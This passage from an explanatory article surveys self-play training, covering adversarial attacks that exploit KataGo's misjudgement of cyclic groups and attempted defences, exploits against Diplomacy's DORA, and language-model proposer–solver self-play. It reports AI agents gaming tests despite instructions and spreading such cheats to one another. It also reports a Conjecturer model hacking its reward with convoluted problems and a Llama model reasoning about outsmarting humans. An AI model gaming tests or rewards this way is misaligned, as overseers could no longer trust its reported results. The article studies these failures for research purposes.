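3. When the adversary looks ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Start with an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary wins often enough, switch to a stronger version or give KataGo more search.

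The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its parameters.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers easily fixed this weakness by preventing KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

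They then repeated the attack on the repaired program. The new adversary was trained with 14% as much compute as KataGo and won all 1,048 games when the repaired KataGo played without search. Against the original at 4,096 visits, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, so Wang and colleagues know that it exploits a specific weakness in its opponent and isn't simply a stronger program.

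### The groups KataGo misjudges

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a group that forms a loop, then surrounds it. In one game described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary starts the encirclement at move 74 with stones that look dead and takes more than 100 moves to complete it. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the group with straightforward moves and won by a huge margin. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

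KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that Go programs struggle to judge these cyclic groups, which are normally very rare. He also proposed that the network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and that the rule fails on larger groups. For example, if the network passes information about empty points from stone to stone, the same information might travel around a loop more than once and make the group look safer than it is.

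People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai with cyclic attacks, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

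### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had already begun the first in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with cyclic groups. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network gradually combines information from small patches of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. They trained this program from scratch by self-play and estimate that it reached the level of top human players.

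The table gives results for cyclic attacks trained or retrained against each program. The May 2023 figures come from Wang and colleagues, and the 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65 |
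| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The rows show that no defence stopped a newly trained attacker. They don't show that KataGo got worse over time, because the attackers differed in design and training. Each defence worked well against attacks that the program had already trained on. After nine rounds of this training, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier adversaries when it used a modest amount of search. But the next adversary could win with a slightly different loop, or different stones inside it, variations that a person would find about equally easy to handle.

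The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program, beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096 visits. More rounds might eventually cover the remaining variations, but the computing power required is an obstacle, since training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defences.

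Another adversary exploited a weakness that did not involve cyclic groups and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to recapture a stone, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it.

Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer did not remove the weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. This suggests that convolution was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training instead, although they can't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning.

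The attack results above stop at May 2024, so they don't show how exploitable today's KataGo networks are. The release page for KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* lists version 1.18.1 as the latest, and recent versions support transformer networks. Further training on cyclic positions may have helped, but the switch to transformers is no reason to assume that the problem is gone. The successful human attacks on the other Go programs date from 2023 or earlier.

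### Exploiting DORA

DORA, the program that beat top players at two-player Diplomacy, was also easy to exploit. Bakhtin and colleagues froze it and trained opponents against it in several ways. The table gives the opponents' win rates. The last column gives their win rates when DORA also used its double oracle step during play to search for orders that its proposal network had missed.

| How the opponent trained | Against DORA (%) | Against DORA with extra search (%) |
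|---|---|---|
| A standard method that treats DORA as part of the environment | 77.0 | – |
| From DORA's own networks, learning new values and orders | 90.5 | 85.8 |
| From DORA's own networks, learning new values only | 65.7 | 60.5 |

Extra search helped DORA only a little. The strongest opponent started with a copy of DORA's networks, an advantage that the Go adversaries lacked.

Bakhtin and colleagues did not find these results surprising. In Diplomacy, as in matching pennies, players move simultaneously, so a good player has to randomise in the right proportions. An opponent that exploits a fixed policy does not need to randomise in this way.

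A 90.5% win rate also doesn't prove that the opponent found a strange blind spot. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that some superhuman Go programs beat others nearly every time without being trained to exploit them. The Go adversaries lost to amateurs, which ruled out greater general strength as the explanation for their wins, but the win rates against DORA can't rule it out alone. Under either explanation, DORA was far from an equilibrium even though it beat the best available people.

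### Why practice against copies leaves gaps

Self-play improves a policy in the positions that its own games reach. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of training positions that are $s$, and $\ell(s)$ is the network's error there, training reduces the average

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\ell(s).$$

Suppose that one position in a million contains a cyclic group, and the network misjudges all of them. Correcting every mistake would barely change the network's average error, so training is unlikely to use much of the network's capacity to correct them. But an adversary that creates a cyclic group in every game can exploit the same mistake to win.

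The copies also fail to exploit each other's mistakes. If KataGo's network rates a cyclic group as safe, the opposing copy does too and has no reason to play the 100 moves needed to surround it. More search lowers the attacker's win rate, but that search relies on the same faulty estimates. Self-play finds weaknesses that a slight change in play would expose, so the remaining ones take a dedicated search for exploits to find.

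The proofs that idealised self-play approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games don't rule out such gaps. They assume that learning handles every position correctly, but a network trained on a sample of games has to generalise to positions it hasn't seen.

A high rating doesn't reveal the gaps either, because it summarises results against the opponents a program has played. If one opponent in a thousand beats a program every time, the program's average score falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. The Elo system also treats strength as a single number. It predicts that a player rated $D$ points below its opponent scores

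$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}.$$

Under the Elo system, a player rated 2,000 points below its opponent is expected to win about one game in 100,000. No single Elo rating can describe a Go adversary that loses to amateurs but beats KataGo in 97% of games. This adversary also complicates the spinning-top model of Go, in which cycles become rare among strong players. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled players from standard search programs, and such a sample is unlikely to contain a weak player that specialises in beating a strong one.

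Gigaflow's random rewards, blind drivers and sudden braking widen the range of situations that self-play reaches, which probably explains part of its success with unfamiliar traffic. But random variation rarely produces a plan that takes 100 moves to carry out. Leagues with exploiters search for weaknesses more deliberately, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying population methods in Go, as well as methods that approximate an equilibrium more directly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not train an adversary against Gigaflow, so its exploitability is unknown despite its record of 3 million km between incidents.

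## Do the same problems appear when language models train by self-play?

Researchers also train language models by self-play, in two main ways. Two copies of a model can play a game against each other, or a *proposer* can set tasks for a *solver* as both improve. The aim is usually to improve the model's general reasoning, so a high score in the game or on the proposer's tasks matters only if the skill carries over to other tasks.

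### Two copies play a game

In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained language models by self-play on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a very small form of poker), and a simple negotiation game.

1. Pick a game and give both seats to the same model, with a prompt that identifies each seat's role.
2. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move.
3. At the end, the winner earns 1 and the loser −1, or both earn 0 for a draw.
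4. Subtract the average reward $b$ for that role in that game, which gives the advantage $A = R - b$.
5. Apply each player's advantage to everything it wrote, then repeat with the updated model in both seats.

The fourth step corrects for the players' unequal chances of winning by subtracting a separate average reward for each position. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.2, a win has an advantage of 0.8 for that player and 1.2 for the other. When Liu and colleagues trained without these separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. Noisy updates began to remove the reasoning, and the reward had no term for reasoning to counteract them.

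With the correction, self-play raised the average score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent, a small Gemini model, also helped less than self-play. The model's win rate against the Gemini model rose from 0% to 62.5%. In self-play, its win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed at 51–52%, so it kept facing opponents of about equal strength, as in self-play for board games.

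Some of the gain may come from the model learning to answer in a usable form. Before training, the Qwen model won fewer games of noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker against a Gemini model than a player choosing moves at random, probably because some of its answers were invalid. Two models that had already had further training gained much less from SPIRAL, 2.0 and 1.4 points.

### A model sets its own tasks

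In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model both propose and solve tasks. Every task involves a short program, an input and the resulting output.

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The task is valid only if the program finishes without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages and gives the same output both times.
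3. The solver sees part of the task and fills in the rest. It predicts the output, finds an input that gives the output, or writes a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the answer, and a correct one earns the solver 1.
5. The proposer earns a reward based on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

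6. Training updates the model on both roles, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted responses.

If the solver succeeds with probability $p$ and makes $n$ attempts, the proposer's expected reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^n$. With eight attempts, this is highest when $p$ is about 26%. The reward therefore favors tasks that the solver usually fails but sometimes solves. These are harder than tasks with a 50% success rate, where success-or-failure results vary most.

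Without the rule for $\bar r = 0$, the proposer's reward and the solver's average score would always add up to 1, making the game equivalent to a zero-sum one. The proposer could then win by setting impossible tasks. The designer of a Go system wants a player that wins, but the designer here doesn't want a proposer that simply defeats the solver. The minimax guarantee is therefore little use here, and the designer has to use the reward to define what makes a task good.

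Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best similar model trained on problems collected by people. Training the proposer contributed little to such gains. For the general-purpose version of the model, the average rose from 39.8% to 46.8% with the full method and to 45.4% when they trained only the solver.

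A Llama model trained the same way sometimes wrote disturbing reasoning, including an aim to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few examples can't show that self-play caused this, but a reward that checks only the answer doesn't penalize such reasoning.

### When the model agrees with its own mistakes

Absolute Zero uses Python both to filter tasks and to mark answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues separated these two roles in *Survive or Collapse* (2026), using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that predicted the outputs of programs it had written.

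The filter admitted a program to training only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, any readable proposal entered. The solver earned its reward either for correct answers or for agreement, meaning the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer earned more for harder tasks. The researchers measured difficulty by comparing the solver's answers with either the program's real output or the proposer's claimed output.

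They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators, where a valid program always gives one definite whole number. The table shows accuracy after training, in per cent. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the toy language.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correctness | Real output | 71 | 61 |
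| On | Agreement | Real output | 67 | 63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Correctness | Real output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Correctness | Claimed output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.7 | 18 |

In Python, every run with the filter learned, and every run without it collapsed. The agreement reward fails in a way that resembles the road game. Suppose ten of the 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and six give the right one. Each wrong answer gets a reward of 10/16 and each right one gets 6/16, so training favours the wrong answer. Once all 16 attempts agree, they all get a reward of 1, so the reward no longer favours changing the answer. The solver has then failed at its task, whereas drivers in the road game lose nothing by settling on the left.

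Agreement still worked when the filter was on. One likely reason is that correct attempts at a well-defined task reach the same answer while mistakes vary, which makes the right answer a focal point.

The correctness reward failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so no answer was reliably right. The toy language doesn't allow such programs, and solvers rewarded for correctness there stayed near their starting accuracy. Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on the filter, not the reward. That fits the Python results, but in the toy language rewarding correctness was enough to prevent collapse, though not to produce much learning. They explain this by treating the language itself as a filter.

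A better-informed proposer could also make things worse. In Python without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement among its own attempts collapsed faster when the proposer measured difficulty against real outputs than when the proposer used its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They argue that a proposer informed by real outputs amplifies the solver's false signal by writing clean, well-structured tasks, on which the solver's attempts most easily converge on the same answer, right or wrong.

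The explanation is plausible but incomplete. With the filter on, all tasks were well defined, and agreement led to correct answers. In the toy language, the solver paired with the better-informed proposer also ended with higher accuracy, 38% against 18%.

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of invalid programs through the filter, using the agreement reward and the proposer's own claims. At 5%, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new tasks of the same kind fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. That accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak of 20%, but dropped to 0.4% at 40%. Even at 40%, an average that included other kinds of task stayed slightly above its starting level, so a designer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

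In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% when the filter stayed strict. The same leak from the start had barely lowered accuracy, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

Learning can still stop even with a strict filter. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new tasks entered the pool, and progress stopped once the solver had exhausted the old ones. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which extends proposer–solver training to longer tasks, also discards tasks it can't verify and gives the proposer no reward for them.

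### Valid tasks that teach nothing

A task can pass every check and still be useless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. They wanted it to solve a fixed set of 3,323 problems. For each unsolved problem, a proposer called the Conjecturer wrote a simpler, related one for the solver to practise on.

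The Conjecturer learned to write long, convoluted statements when its reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded. More than 80% of these statements ended in several alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the target problems, and the Conjecturer's conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove more of these practice problems than before, but this didn't help it with the targets.

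This is reward hacking caused by a misspecified reward. The designers wanted useful practice, but the solve rate measures only difficulty. Lean checked every proof correctly, but that did not prevent the reward hacking.

Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the *Guide*, played by a frozen copy of the starting model. It scores each practice problem for relevance to the target and for clarity, and the Conjecturer earns

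$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

$R_{\text{solve}}$ is one minus the solve rate, or zero if the problem was never solved or was among the easiest 30%. Because the two scores are multiplied, a convoluted problem gets little reward even if its difficulty is ideal.

The Guide kept the practice problems close to the targets in length and form, but its effect on the final result was modest. Curves fitted to the training runs predicted that the solver would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Showing the Conjecturer an unsolved target had a larger effect. With neither the targets nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the target problems.

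The Guide also depended on human judgement. The researchers watched a long trial run, looked for flaws in the generated problems, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them. If the Conjecturer found a new flaw, they might have to repeat the process. *CompassPlay* (2026) goes further and replaces the usual difficulty reward with one based on where a task moves the solver.

### Cheating that spreads by example

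Language models can also pick up reward hacking from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of one of six commercial models. About 80% of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. In teams, agents could also read a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not.

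When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. These two groups arose naturally, so some problems may have led both the agent and its teammates to cheat more. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the file. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-terra, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

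Marking a cheat as rejected made agents less likely to copy it, but many still did. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer judged the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one of these cheats also cheated. Agents may have copied rejected cheats because the code still showed a working method.

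Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But in networks working on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

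This differs from self-play, where a reward changes the network's parameters and the resulting habit appears in later games even if nobody demonstrates it. Vaid's models had fixed parameters, and the "accepted" label was only text they read, so the effect mostly disappeared once that text was gone. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

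The cheat is not a convention either, because it passes the test whatever the other agents do. But if developers trained models on the work of such teams and rewarded passing tests, the examples could make cheats more common and the reward could then make them permanent. Vaid leaves open whether this would happen.

### Does human text work as an anchor?

Language models start from human text, so they already share many human conventions, including language itself. This gives them an advantage over the Overcooked and Hanabi agents that learned from scratch. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) trained models on a negotiation game that could be made cooperative, competitive or a mixture, repeatedly fine-tuning each model on a selection of its own games. Scores rose to 14–17 times the original level in self-play and 2.5–6 times with people,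 so training against copies had clearly taught the models something that worked with human partners in both cooperation and competition.

However, pretraining is more like a human starting point than an anchor policy, because it doesn't penalise later departures from human behaviour. In Diplomacy, agents that started from human play drifted away from it once self-play began. Pu and colleagues included a small penalty for departing from a reference model in all their runs, but the runs without a filter still collapsed.

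Models trained on human text don't necessarily play like people to begin with. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs with exploitable patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on.

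The researchers then searched for short programs that predicted each player's next move. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent had chosen each move. The best one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracked which move tended to follow which. Programs fitted to people predicted the models less well, and vice versa. These programs describe behaviour and may not match how people or models decide.

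The comparison covers average players in one small game, and newer models may differ. It also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Still, it suggests that a language model is a risky substitute for a human partner when researchers test whether an agent plays well with people.

### Tasks without a win condition

The systems above all judge success by a game result, a Python program or a proof checker. Essays and research ideas have none of these. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found that most studies stay with tasks a program can check. For other tasks, designers have to use another model's opinion or agreement between attempts, which can reward a shared mistake.

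Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 examples chosen to expose a bias towards length, formatting or a confident tone. Without a scoring guide, none of the judges averaged more than 54% accuracy. A guide raised the averages to between 64% and 84%. The examples were deliberately misleading, so these judges would make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers. But a model that trains against a judge tends to learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, so misleading answers would become more common during self-play.
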